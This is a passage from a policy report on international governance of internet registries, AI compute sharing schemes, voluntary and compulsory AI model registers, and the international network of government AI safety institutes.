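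The council, whose members come from all five regions, held three public consultations. It delivered its third draft to the heads of the registries on 28 July 2026, according to the NRO's *Process for the review of ICP-2 and Timeline*. The registry heads and ICANN must still decide how to approve it, so ICP-2 remains in force.

Under the NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 3*, each registry would undergo an audit every five years and a separate compliance review if a failure was suspected, with safeguards against misuse. A registry that fell short would normally get a plan to correct the problems. If its services were in danger, ICANN and two-thirds of the registries could bring in a temporary operator for up to 90 days, and the registry could also request one. As a last resort, ICANN could withdraw recognition with the support of two-thirds of the other registries, which means at least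 three of the four. Nobody could amend the rules during an emergency or a removal.

These penalties start mild and become harsher, much like those in Ostrom's villages. The last one, removal, is credible because the registries also depend on a shared register. Networks elsewhere treat AFRINIC's records as authoritative partly because ICANN and the other four registries do, and those bodies could recognize a successor instead. But removal would disrupt thousands of members who had done nothing wrong, so the other registries would be slow to vote for it.

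The proposed rules might have helped AFRINIC in 2022 by allowing an outside review to begin as soon as it lost its board. A 90-day operator would have been less useful in a receivership that has lasted more than three years. The draft also cannot bind a Mauritian judge. A receiver with orders to preserve AFRINIC's assets would probably have needed the court's permission to hand its database to anyone else, and Cloud Innovation could have opposed the request.

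African governments are considering a larger role. Smart Africa, an alliance of African states, has drafted a plan for a Council of African Internet Governance Agencies that would stand between the existing multistakeholder community and ministers. CircleID's *Authority Formation and Legitimacy in Parallel Governance Tracks* notes that the plan names AFRINIC as an institution to reform, while AFRINIC has been consulting its members on new bylaws through a separate process. ICANN has helped pay for the Smart Africa work but says it does not direct the results.

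## Attempts to pool AI compute across countries

The regional registries could allocate internet addresses by need because they controlled most of the supply from the start. But companies and governments already own the world's AI compute, so a forum that wants to share it has to persuade an owner to lend machines or a donor to pay. Governments, universities and charities have announced several such schemes since early 2024, but few have published any figures for machine time. The clearest figure for Africa comes from an Italian supercomputing centre.

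### What governments agreed to in New Delhi

The AI Impact Summit of February 2026 had seven working groups, and India chaired the one on "democratizing AI resources" with Kenya and Egypt. Singh and Garg (2026) report in *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* that more than 30 countries took part. The group produced the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI and a plan for a sharing platform called MAITRI.

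Ninety-two countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). In it, they only "take note" of the charter "as a voluntary and non-binding framework". Diplomats use "take note" to acknowledge a document without approving it. The notes to Singh and Garg's conversation therefore overstate the charter's status when they say that the declaration adopted it.

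A smaller group does seem to have signed the charter. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists it as a separate document, and CPPR, an Indian think tank, says that 22 countries signed but doesn't name them. CPPR also says that 22 countries are behind the Trusted AI Commons, a library of safety tools from the same summit, so one of the figures may be a mistake.

According to the declaration, the charter is meant to promote access to basic AI resources, support innovation that suits local needs and make national AI sectors more resilient, within national law. A government could favour all of these aims without giving other countries access to its compute.

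At the summit, MAITRI was still a proposal for a platform through which countries could share compute, data and models. Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who chaired the working group, describes it in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). Participation would be voluntary, and each country would choose which parts to adopt. Garg hoped it would increase the use of existing machines and lower the cost of arranging access.

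Progress since then has been slow. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan et al., 2026) found in March that the Delhi initiatives were at an early stage and that the declaration had no mechanism for tracking them. The summits also have no permanent secretariat, so no office can ask signatories what they have lent. In May, Garg said the real work was only beginning. When Indian and Swiss officials met to prepare for the 2027 summit in Geneva, wider access to compute was still among the "potential areas" for joint work, according to Free Press Journal's *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties*. There are no reports that either the charter or MAITRI has delivered any machine time.

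### A Gavi for compute

At the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, Fabro Steibel proposed an alliance that was more ambitious because it would handle money. He based it on three functions of Gavi, the vaccine alliance. According to Digital Watch, one group would collect and account for the money, another would specify what to buy, and a third would decide how to share it out. Elena Estavillo Flores, a former Mexican telecoms regulator, wanted civil society groups to monitor the sharing, since compute allocated to wherever it is most productive will mostly go to places that already have some.

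Gavi relies on formal agreements as well as goodwill. Donors sign multi-year funding agreements, UNICEF places most of the orders, and recipient countries pay a share that rises with their income. In 2009 donors made a legally binding commitment of $1.5 billion to top up the price for companies that supplied a pneumococcal vaccine cheaply, which gave manufacturers a reason to build capacity before orders arrived. A compute fund could copy this by ordering several years of machine time in advance, but it would then be a buyer with contracts as well as a forum.

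The fund Steibel proposed for countries with little compute would also be a weaker buyer than Gavi, which he said was responsible for more than a third of the vaccines bought in the world each year. The fund would be a minor customer in a market where five American companies own most of the machines. It could probably get a volume discount but could hardly dictate terms. Steibel himself thought the comparison held only in part. Nobody appears to have set up the fund since he proposed it.

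At the same session, Canadian official Alisson O'Beirne announced $10 million for what the session report calls an "equal compute network". The report attributes the money in one place to Canada's International Development Research Centre, working with Britain's Foreign Office, and in another says that both bodies committed it. It doesn't specify the network's machines, users or start date. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, the full $10 million would rent about 460 chips continuously for a year.

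The idea of a UN fund dates back to at least September 2024, when a UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI that would take both money and contributions in kind, such as machine time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* proposes a variant, a public infrastructure hub modeled on India's shared digital payment system that would give partner countries compute credits. But a payment system costs little to extend to one more user, whereas an hour of chip time can be used only once. No lender was named in Geneva, so both proposals still lack a party to provide the compute they depend on.

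### The Swiss-led network

Switzerland's foreign ministry and its two federal institutes of technology launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) in January 2024. The other founders were supercomputing centres in Switzerland and Finland, a European research network, and Data Science Africa, which links data scientists across Africa. ETH Zurich (2024) explained that researchers would apply with a project, receive only resources they could not get elsewhere, and publish the results. From the start, the founders could offer time on two of Europe's most powerful supercomputers, Alps in Switzerland and LUMI in Finland, but they still had to secure financing.

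ICAIN supported three pilot projects in its first year. *The International Computation and AI Network*, a page by the Finnish centre CSC, lists them as weather prediction for African farming, a smartphone tool for spotting plant disease, and AI models for humanitarian work. Ciira Maina of Data Science Africa told SWI swissinfo.ch that the network had provided expertise as well as computers and let researchers work on a larger scale (*How a Swiss-led global network fosters greater access to AI*). The International Committee of the Red Cross, which holds confidential records of conversations in war zones, joined because it did not want to depend on a supplier that might later cause it trouble.

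There is little evidence that the network has grown beyond its pilots. The founders expected it to be fully operational by early 2025. Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that in July of that year a Swiss state secretary was still talking about setting up the institution and looking for partners, and the researchers on the panel asked for more funding. *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence*, published by the Swiss government's About Switzerland in July 2026, praises the network but doesn't give its machine hours, number of users or budget.

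ICAIN has probably helped the people in its pilots. Its members contributed spare capacity on machines they already had, and Switzerland gained some diplomatic credit at modest cost. These benefits justify running three projects, but they don't give anyone a reason to expand to hundreds.

### How much machine time is at stake

On 10 February 2026, the Embassy of Italy in Kenya announced an Italian grant of 1.5 million GPU-hours for 130 African innovators (*Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact*, 2026). A GPU-hour is one hour of use of a GPU, the usual type of AI chip. Cineca, an Italian supercomputing centre, provides the time through the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which Italy runs with the UN Development Programme and which G7 leaders endorsed. Amazon and Microsoft added credits for their cloud services. Split equally, the grant would give each innovator about 11,500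 GPU-hours, enough to run one chip continuously for about sixteen months.

Nobody has published how many of the hours the 130 have used. In UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (June 2026), the hub reported seven partnerships between African innovators and European companies.

Ten days after the Nairobi announcement, Shikoh Gitau, who founded the Kenyan technology company Qhala, told the Delhi session that she estimated Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and has about 5 per cent of that. She said that having a definite number had made it easier to negotiate with the Italians. The table converts her figures and some others into the number of chips running all year. The comparison is rough because the chips differ in speed.

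| | GPU-hours | Chips running all year |
|---|---|---|
| Africa's present access, on Gitau's figures | 125,000 a year | 14 |
| Africa's annual need, on Gitau's figures | 2.5 million | 285 |
| Cineca's grant to African innovators | 1.5 million | 171 |
| One round of a Swiss national research scheme | 8.5 million | 970 |
| India's public GPUs, if all ran all year | 333 million | 38,000 |

If Gitau's estimate is roughly right, Africa needs very little compute. A year's supply would cost $6.25 million at the assumed price of $2.50 an hour, and less than 1 per cent of India's public machines could provide it. She presumably counted what African developers could use soon, given their numbers and their access to electricity. Her estimate excludes any attempt to compete at the frontier, where a single training run on 100,000 chips for three months would take about 220 million chip-hours.

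Scarcity is a poor explanation for why so little of this kind of access has been provided. Few owners of compute have a duty to lend it abroad or a budget for doing so. Italy had a reason in its Mattei Plan, the government's programme for closer ties with Africa, and a public computing centre that could carry out the decision to lend.

### Pools with a budget

The US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, as required by a presidential order. Researchers and teachers at American institutions submit a short proposal describing their project and which machine would suit it. Reviewers check that the project is feasible and needs the resource, and successful applicants get a free allocation on a specific supercomputer or cloud. The pilot has supported over 600 projects.

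Federal agencies give the pilot time on supercomputers they already fund, and companies donate resources too. Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits, and Nvidia promised $30 million in support, mostly access to its own cloud service. These donations are voluntary, and critics could object that they train young researchers on the donors' products. If a company withdraws, the pilot can still use the public machines. The pilot's own future was less secure because a bill to make the resource permanent lapsed when the 2023–24 Congress ended.

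Europe has gone further in writing the terms for sharing compute into law. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking is an EU body that buys supercomputers and funds research on them. Its board consists of the European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). Under its founding regulation, the EU receives time on each machine in proportion to what it pays towards it, up to half of the total time. The countries that host and co-finance the machine share the rest.

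The EU paid for about half of LUMI, a shared supercomputer, and receives half of its computing time, which it gives to applicants from across the participating states. A group of eleven countries led by Finland paid for the other half, and each receives computing time in proportion to its contribution. Estonia could not have bought such a machine alone, but it owns a small, defined share of this one. If it stopped paying, it would lose its computing time and could not remove its share of the hardware.

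The AI Factories are centres that add staff, training and data to these supercomputers. Start-ups and small companies can apply for free, taxpayer-funded computing time. Allocations range from small trials that staff approve within days to large ones that expert reviewers assess. In April 2026 EuroHPC JU signed a contract for a new AI supercomputer at the Italian factory in Bologna (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Cineca, the centre behind the largest African grant, will run it, so these public budgets also support Cineca.

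EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, a national scheme, uses the same Swiss supercomputer as ICAIN. It planned to distribute 10 to 20 million GPU-hours in 2026, with two rounds a year for projects that need more than 500,000 hours each. Researchers from abroad may join, but each team needs a key member from a Swiss academic institution. EPFL reports that the third round allocated 8.5 million hours. Switzerland owns the machine and sets the terms in both schemes, but only the one that serves its own universities publishes hours in the millions.

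None of these pools is open to researchers worldwide. An African researcher, for example, can usually get access only with a partner in the country or region that funds the pool. This restriction is unfair to outsiders, but it also helps sustain funding because finance ministers can see who benefits.

### When all the lenders want their machines back

Suppose ten members each pledge 1,000 AI chips (accelerators) to a pool for researchers elsewhere. Each member then lends 730,000 chip-hours over a 730-hour month. In an ordinary month most of the chips would be idle, so an hour is worth only about $0.50 to its owner, and lending costs each member about $365,000. If membership is worth $1 million a month to each of them in goodwill, influence and the right to borrow, all ten stay.

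Then a new kind of model raises demand everywhere at once. An accelerator-hour is now worth $5, and lending for the month costs each member $3.65 million. A member that takes its machines back gains $2.65 million, even after losing that month's benefit of membership. All ten members have the same reason to withdraw in the same month, so the pool falls from 10,000 accelerators to none just when borrowers need them most. If each member's demand had peaked in a different month, only one would have left at a time and the pool would have kept 9,000 accelerators.

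The threat of exclusion can keep some lenders in the pool. A member loses a net benefit of $635,000 for each ordinary month it is excluded, so the threat of a five-month exclusion would be enough to make it stay. But the members with the most compute to lend are the hardest to keep, because they have little use for borrowing rights. If membership is worth only $400,000 a month to such a lender, it gains a net $35,000 in an ordinary month and would lose $3.25 million by staying through the peak, so the others would have to exclude it for nearly eight years to outweigh that loss.

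Countries have already tried pooling vaccines through COVAX, which Gavi helped to lead. COVAX planned to deliver about two billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine by the end of 2021 and relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer. When infections in India surged in the spring of 2021, the government held back exports to vaccinate its own people, and COVAX received almost nothing from its main supplier for months. Rich countries had meanwhile bought much of the early supply elsewhere, and COVAX ended the year with fewer than half of the planned doses delivered. Gavi's good record of buying ordinary childhood vaccines, which rich countries do not compete for in an emergency, did not carry over to COVAX.

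If each of the ten members paid a $3 million deposit to a neutral holder and forfeited it by withdrawing, none would gain by leaving at a price of $5 an hour. At $10, the gain from leaving would be $6.3 million and the deposit would no longer deter withdrawal, so the members would have to set it for the highest price they can imagine. Requiring that much money up front would discourage lenders that planned to leave when it suited them, which is useful, but it would also discourage some honest ones that are short of cash.

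Prepaid credits make the promise of compute enforceable in court. A donor pays the owner in a month when demand is low, and the owner then owes the hours under a contract. A credit in dollars buys fewer hours when prices rise, which is also when the borrower can least afford to add to it. For example, $1.46 million buys 730,000 hours at $2 each but only 292,000 at $5. A credit in hours leaves that risk with the owner, which will charge more for it. The cloud credits that companies donate are usually in dollars.

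With reciprocal quotas, a member may draw as many computing hours as it has lent. A country whose machines are idle in summer can lend then and borrow in winter, and it has a reason to lend as much as it borrows. But if all ten members try to draw their hours in the same month, the pool can't supply them all. Countries that own no machines, which the pool was meant to serve, also start with no hours to draw unless a donor provides them.

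The easiest remedy may be for a pool to promise borrowers less. It could offer only spare hours and warn borrowers that their jobs might stop at short notice. Lenders would then not have to share compute when demand peaks, so they would have no reason to leave. Many research jobs can tolerate such interruptions. Someone training a model to recognise diseased cassava leaves, for example, can pause for three weeks and then resume, provided the software saves its progress. The pool would not be suitable for a hospital's diagnostic service, which has to run every day.

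### National machines and the case for sharing

Governments that can afford it are mostly buying their own compute. India, the main sponsor of MAITRI, approved a national AI programme in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about $1.25 billion at the time), according to PIB, the government's press office. The programme has provided more than 38,000 GPUs, and CPPR reports that the government has committed to more. The EU and Switzerland are also expanding their domestic compute while they discuss sharing it with other countries.

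Countries have reasons beyond pride to own AI compute. Another country can restrict chip exports or cut off remote access, but it cannot take back a machine already installed in Hyderabad. Ownership on a large scale is expensive, however. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), of the research institute Carnegie India, ask whether India would do better to seek "strategic leverage" than to attempt "sovereignty moonshots".

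The best argument for sharing compute is that it reduces idle time. If ten countries each need 300 accelerators in most months and 900 in one busy month, ten separate centres would need 9,000 in total, and most would stand idle for most of the year. One shared centre would need only 3,600 if every country's busy month were different, but the full 9,000 if they all coincided. Simultaneous peaks therefore remove much of the reason for having a pool, as well as driving lenders out of it. Research demand probably peaks at the same time less often than commercial demand, since term dates, harvests and grant deadlines vary from place to place.

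Martin Tisné, who leads the AI partnership Current AI, warned in Delhi about "white elephant" data centres that go unused because a country lacks suitable data, models or skilled people. A shared centre spreads that risk, along with fixed costs such as buildings, cooling and engineers. Estavillo Flores made a similar point about Latin America, where single governments can't afford the investment, though she doubted that several governments together could manage it without private money.

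Joint buying is easier to arrange than joint ownership. Shaun Seow of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance suggested pooling the demand of charities and other public-interest groups to get better prices from cloud companies. Every member of a buying group wants the discount and would lose it by leaving. The group also needs no lender, so organizing one is probably the most promising task here for a non-binding forum.

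Seow was more doubtful about sharing machines across Asia. A signal between India and Indonesia takes 50 to 100 milliseconds, and many countries require companies to process certain data within their borders. The delay would annoy users of a live service, but it hardly matters to someone who submits a training job and collects the result the next morning. The data laws are the harder obstacle, at least for health and government records.

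Some countries have more serious shortages than computing time. Gitau has ranked African countries by demand for compute and by readiness for investment. Nigeria ranks first for demand but has trouble with electricity and weak institutions. Vilas Dhar, head of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, questioned whether poor countries should put data centres ahead of household electricity.

### Services instead of machines

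Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI argued in 2025 that many governments mainly want the benefits of compute and can get them without owning any. OpenAI offers free versions of its products, and people with poor connections can reach its models through WhatsApp. Such access is clearly more useful to a farmer with a sick goat than a share in a supercomputer. It also benefits OpenAI, which gains users and keeps control of the machines and the models.

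Services don't meet the needs of people who must change the model or keep their data from the supplier. Building a system that understands a language with few written texts, for example, requires training or adapting a model, which takes compute. The Red Cross wanted control over its records. Garg said that most of the countries his working group consulted wanted "agency" in AI as well as access to it. A company can also change its prices or withdraw a service, so relying on services carries the same risk as relying on a lender who may leave.

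Open models avoid some of the problems of sharing computers across countries. In 2025 Swiss researchers used the Alps supercomputer to train Apertus, a language model that covers more than a thousand languages. They published the training method and the model, which anyone may copy and adapt under its licence. Adapting Apertus to a new language takes far less computing time than training a model from scratch, and downloaded copies keep working whatever the Swiss decide later. Switzerland has to pay for the training only once, however many countries use the model. Users still need their own access to hardware to run it, and the larger version needs several powerful chips.

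## Voluntary and compulsory registers of AI models

A developer gives up far less by telling others about a model than by lending them machines to run one. A non-binding forum should therefore find it easier to keep a model register than to run a pool of compute, as long as it asks for facts that developers are willing to share. However, the information developers would rather withhold is often what officials and rivals would learn most from.

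### What a register would hold

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed proposal for compulsory registers kept by national governments. Its case therefore applies only partly to a voluntary forum, but its list of contents would suit a voluntary or a compulsory register.

In each entry, the developer would identify itself and say whether anyone can download the model. It would give the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), the compute used in training and later refinement, and the amount, type and origin of the training data. It would also outline the model's design, hardware and security measures, and describe what the model does, the results of any tests, and how the developer monitors it after release. Developers would file an entry before releasing a model and check it twice a year. To limit paperwork, they could group related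 models and give full details only for the most capable ones.

McKernon and colleagues give four purposes for such a register. Officials could monitor what the leading models can do and forecast future developments. They could also tell which models an existing rule applies to and whom to contact about a breach. Legislators could write narrower rules, for instance for models above a certain size or with certain biological capabilities. Finally, the register would require governments to hire and train people who understand the entries. Registration would not be a licence, and developers would not have to meet any safety standard to register. McKernon and colleagues compare the proposal with registration in other industries, such as chemicals, where companies must register any substance they make in or import into the EU in quantities above one tonne a year.

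Officials would need nearly every field in the register. A company choosing a chatbot for its call centre might need to know only that the model is registered and how it performed in tests, whereas a rival developer would look first at the data and compute. Partly for that reason, McKernon and colleagues want the register to be "pragmatically confidential".

### Registering a model and disclosing how it was made

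Most developers lose nothing by registering a released model, because they are already advertising it. News of an unreleased model is more sensitive, since rivals can learn from it how far ahead the developer is. Some companies disclose it anyway. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic used an August risk report to reveal a model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. The register that McKernon and colleagues propose would not have required an entry for this model, because developers would have to file only once a model is publicly released.

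Details of how a developer made a model are more useful to others than the other details in a register. Rivals can learn from the compute figure what a result cost and how efficiently the developer achieved it. A description of the training data may help a copyright holder bring a lawsuit. Some places also use compute to decide whether a legal duty applies, which gives a developer near the threshold a reason to report a low figure.

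### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The main voluntary scheme came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 governments began in May 2023. That year they adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. They later asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, to monitor how companies apply it. The OECD opened a reporting framework in February 2025. Participating organisations file a report every year, and the OECD publishes it in full.

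The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as risk assessment, information security, incident management and the labelling of AI-generated content. Organisations had to say, for example, whether they used outside experts to identify risks and how they limited access to unreleased models. The form had no field for training compute or for a list of models. It therefore produced a register of companies' practices, and a report did not necessarily show how many models the company had.

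By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 35 reports in its 2026 round, compared with 25 in the first. The organisations that filed in 2026 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere, as well as RATP, which runs much of the Paris public transport network, and a preparatory school in South Korea, which has now filed twice. No French organisation filed in the first round, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of a revised form. Much of that increase is probably because the French government promoted the reports.

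Several important developers are missing. Meta and xAI did not file in either round, and Amazon has not filed since October 2025. Chinese developers are ineligible because an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or has adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI.

When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 in May, it named about 55 organisations that had pledged to use the new version. Only about 20 had a report on the site by the end of November. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that did not. The OECD encouraged organisations to file by 1 September so that it could include their reports in its next analysis, but the pledge had no deadline, and some of the missing reports may still arrive.

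The OECD checks that a filer is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but it does not verify the substance of the answers. It can delist an organisation that goes more than a year without reporting or whose actions contradict its report. At least nine of the first 25 filers had passed the one-year limit by the end of November. Delisting would do them little harm, because under the terms of the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

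*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 first-round reports and collected 110 survey responses from developers, researchers and others. It found the reports informative but hard to compare or verify. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about models. Most did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones. The reports described safety tests but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show how well the organisations' measures worked.

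The submissions varied widely in length, though length is a poor guide to openness. The table that Bogen and colleagues compiled lists 60 pages for Microsoft and 10 for Anthropic. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny relied heavily on documents they had published elsewhere. The first answer in OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers readers to the company's own Preparedness Framework, and the first in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) begins "Please see". Such links save work, but a company can change the linked page, which makes it difficult to compare answers from year to year.

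*A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) attributes the wide variation between reports partly to the form's loose structure. Many questions asked whether a company did something, but not what exactly it did. Companies also have reasons to keep reports hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues note that some may resist a stricter format if it would expose weaknesses, and that filers interviewed by University of Tokyo researchers objected to having their reports scored or ranked.

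Version 2.0 should make comparison easier. According to Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, it has more closed questions and asks model developers, application developers and deployers for different information. The independent review predates these changes, so it cannot show whether they have worked. The OECD's announcement of the new version mentions AI agents and simpler forms for small companies, but not training compute or a list of models.

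### Compulsory filing in late 2026

New York, California, the EU and China all require some developers to file or publish information, but they ask for different things.

| | What triggers the duty | What the public sees | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and having annual revenue above $500 million | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
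| California | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | A report on each new frontier model and, from large developers, a safety framework | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| EU | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with further duties above 10²⁵ operations | A summary of training data and a list of models with systemic risk | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
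| China | Offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | The names of filed services and their providers | 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) under the algorithm rules, plus suspension |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with registration starting in November 2026. It registers large developers, not each of their models. Companies identify themselves, their owners and a contact, so the state can reach them more easily after an incident but learns little about what they are training. They must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

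California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. When releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions, among other facts. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, so officials receive some information about unreleased models. Anthropic uses a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and describes its broader safety policy as voluntary, so it can change any part of that policy that the law doesn't require.

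The EU comes closest to a register of individual models. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach 10²⁵ operations in training. The law presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, meaning that its effects could spread across the EU market. Providers must also record the training compute and give that record to the EU's AI Office on request. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

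China started requiring providers to file certain algorithms in 2022 and extended the system to generative AI in August 2023. The filing duty depends on a service's potential influence on the public and has no compute threshold. Under the algorithm rules, providers have ten working days after launch to file basic facts and a self-assessment. Generative AI services also need a security assessment, in practice usually before launch, so the system resembles licensing. For a large company, losing permission to operate is a more serious penalty than the fines, which are trivial.

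None of the four requires developers to publish their training compute.

### When buyers insist on an entry

McKernon and colleagues accept that a register may be neither accurate nor useful if developers can ignore it without consequences. Their main remedy is to require businesses to use only registered models, with fines for developers as a second resort. A voluntary forum can't impose such a requirement, but buyers could choose to use only registered models. Bogen and colleagues similarly suggest that governments could count a good Hiroshima report in a company's favour when awarding contracts.

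Suppose a developer makes $1 billion a year in profit from a model and would spend $1 million on filing a register entry. If the entry records only that the model exists, filing is profitable once buyers who provide more than 0.1 per cent of that profit insist on it. If the developer must also describe how it trained the model, and rivals could use the information to take $40 million of its profit, those buyers must provide more than 4.1 per cent. For a market leader with the same profit that would lose $200 million by disclosing its methods, the figure is 20.1 per cent. A few public agencies could therefore persuade developers to register their models' names, but only buyers who make up a large part of the market could persuade the leader to disclose its methods.

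Cloud providers could apply more pressure by refusing to run unlisted models. This would quickly affect OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their compute. But Google and Meta have their own data centres, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be setting conditions for companies that compete with their own models. If the providers agreed among themselves to turn a rival away, they might also break competition law.

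In August 2023, shortly before China's rules on generative AI took effect, Apple removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese store because they lacked the required permits. The developers lost access to iPhone users there without the government having to pursue each one. A cloud provider following a forum's advice would not have the legal reason to act that Apple had.

### Missing, late and false entries

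Suppose buyers who provide 30 per cent of the market leader's profit promise to use only listed models. The leader would lose $300 million a year by staying off the register and save $201 million in filing and disclosure costs, so it should file. But if its model is better than any listed one, every buyer that keeps the promise must use a worse model. If buyers who account for half of that $300 million make exceptions, the leader loses only $150 million, and staying off the register pays. Its closest competitor can then ask why it should keep disclosing its own methods. Buyers would find a rule in procurement law harder to abandon than a public promise, because an official could not waive it just to get a slightly better model.

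Late filing costs the leader $25 million a month if buyers check the register before they sign, but nothing if they accept an assurance that the entry is coming. Developers may replace a model within months, so an entry that arrives half a year late may describe a model that customers no longer use. The Hiroshima framework's annual reports have this weakness too, though it matters less in a description of company practices than in a list of models.

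Understated compute is harder to spot than a missing entry. Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by their top speed, the seconds they ran and their utilisation (the share of top speed they achieved). An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. At 40 per cent utilisation, 30,000 of them would take about 96 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. If the developer reported 30 per cent utilisation, the same run would appear to use 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, below the New York and California thresholds. A cloud provider's bill could confirm the number of chips and days but not the utilisation.

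Officials can catch some false figures by comparing the fields in a register entry. For an ordinary language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the short pieces of text it learns from. One trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens imply about 10²⁶ operations, so a developer that understated the compute would also have to falsify at least one of the other figures. The check is less reliable when a model has also learned by generating answers and receiving scores for them, because that uses a lot of compute that isn't reflected in the size of the original training data.

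A benefit for listed models also rewards developers that file false entries. The leader in the example could save $200 million by inventing its training details. If discovery would cost it a year's business with buyers that insist on a listing, worth $300 million, lying pays on average unless the chance of discovery exceeds two-thirds. A $1 million fine would barely lower that threshold. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would add $600 million to the loss and lower the threshold to about 22 per cent. Someone would still have to check whether entries are true, and the OECD's staff check only that the form is complete. A developer also suffers no harm from a wrong compute figure comparable to that in internet routing, where a network that signs a wrong statement soon loses its own traffic.

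### Trade secrets, security and open-weight models

Developers have a good case for keeping their data recipes and detailed designs secret from rivals, but a weak one for hiding a released model's name or a contact address. The laws already distinguish between some public and confidential information. EU providers keep the technical file for officials and publish only a summary of the training data, while California allows companies to remove trade secrets from what they publish.

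Confidential filing is harder for a voluntary forum. The OECD publishes Hiroshima reports in full and tells organisations to leave confidential information out. Even if a forum could keep entries secret, developers who can't see one another's entries would have to trust the forum that everyone had filed honestly. Reporting compute in broad bands, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, would be a reasonable compromise, because rivals could see roughly how large a training run was without learning exactly how efficient it was.

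Disclosing information to officials carries security risks, as disclosing it to rivals does. A central database of training methods and known weaknesses would attract spies, and McKernon and colleagues warn that some techniques could help less careful developers build dangerous models. They also acknowledge that sharing information might intensify the race between developers. A register could avoid storing the most sensitive material by accepting a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a document that the developer keeps. If officials later had grounds to demand the document, they could recalculate the hash to check whether the developer had altered the document, but they would still have to investigate whether its original contents were true.

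Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, raise fewer worries about secrecy. The files show the parameter count and much of the design, though not the training data or the test results. The EU exempts providers of free and open-source models from much of the required documentation unless the models pose systemic risk.

Deciding who should register an open model is harder when thousands of people adapt it. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That spares hobbyists the paperwork, but a modification that uses little compute can still remove a model's safeguards. Removing the original model from a register would not recall its copies. Buyers have little influence over a developer that gives its model away. A download site such as Hugging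 Face could refuse to host models without a register entry, but the developer could post them elsewhere.

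## Shared testing of AI models by government institutes

Developers can put their own test results in a register, but no one can rely on those results until outsiders have repeated the tests. Several governments have set up institutes for this work, and ten belong to an international network that has tested models jointly three times. Those tests mostly used models that anyone can download, so developers had to share very little. Testing a developer's best model before release is much harder to arrange.

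### The network and its change of name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The American National Standards Institute's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The United States was the first chair. Italy and Germany had signed the founding statement in Seoul that May, but according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the last place in the network went to Kenya. China attended the Bletchley summit but is not a member, according to Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*.

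The network's members planned to work on AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) and risk assessment. In practice they proceed by consensus. A February 2026 statement set out agreed principles, such as reproducibility and transparency, and left other questions open, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). The network can't order a member to join a test or a company to supply a model.

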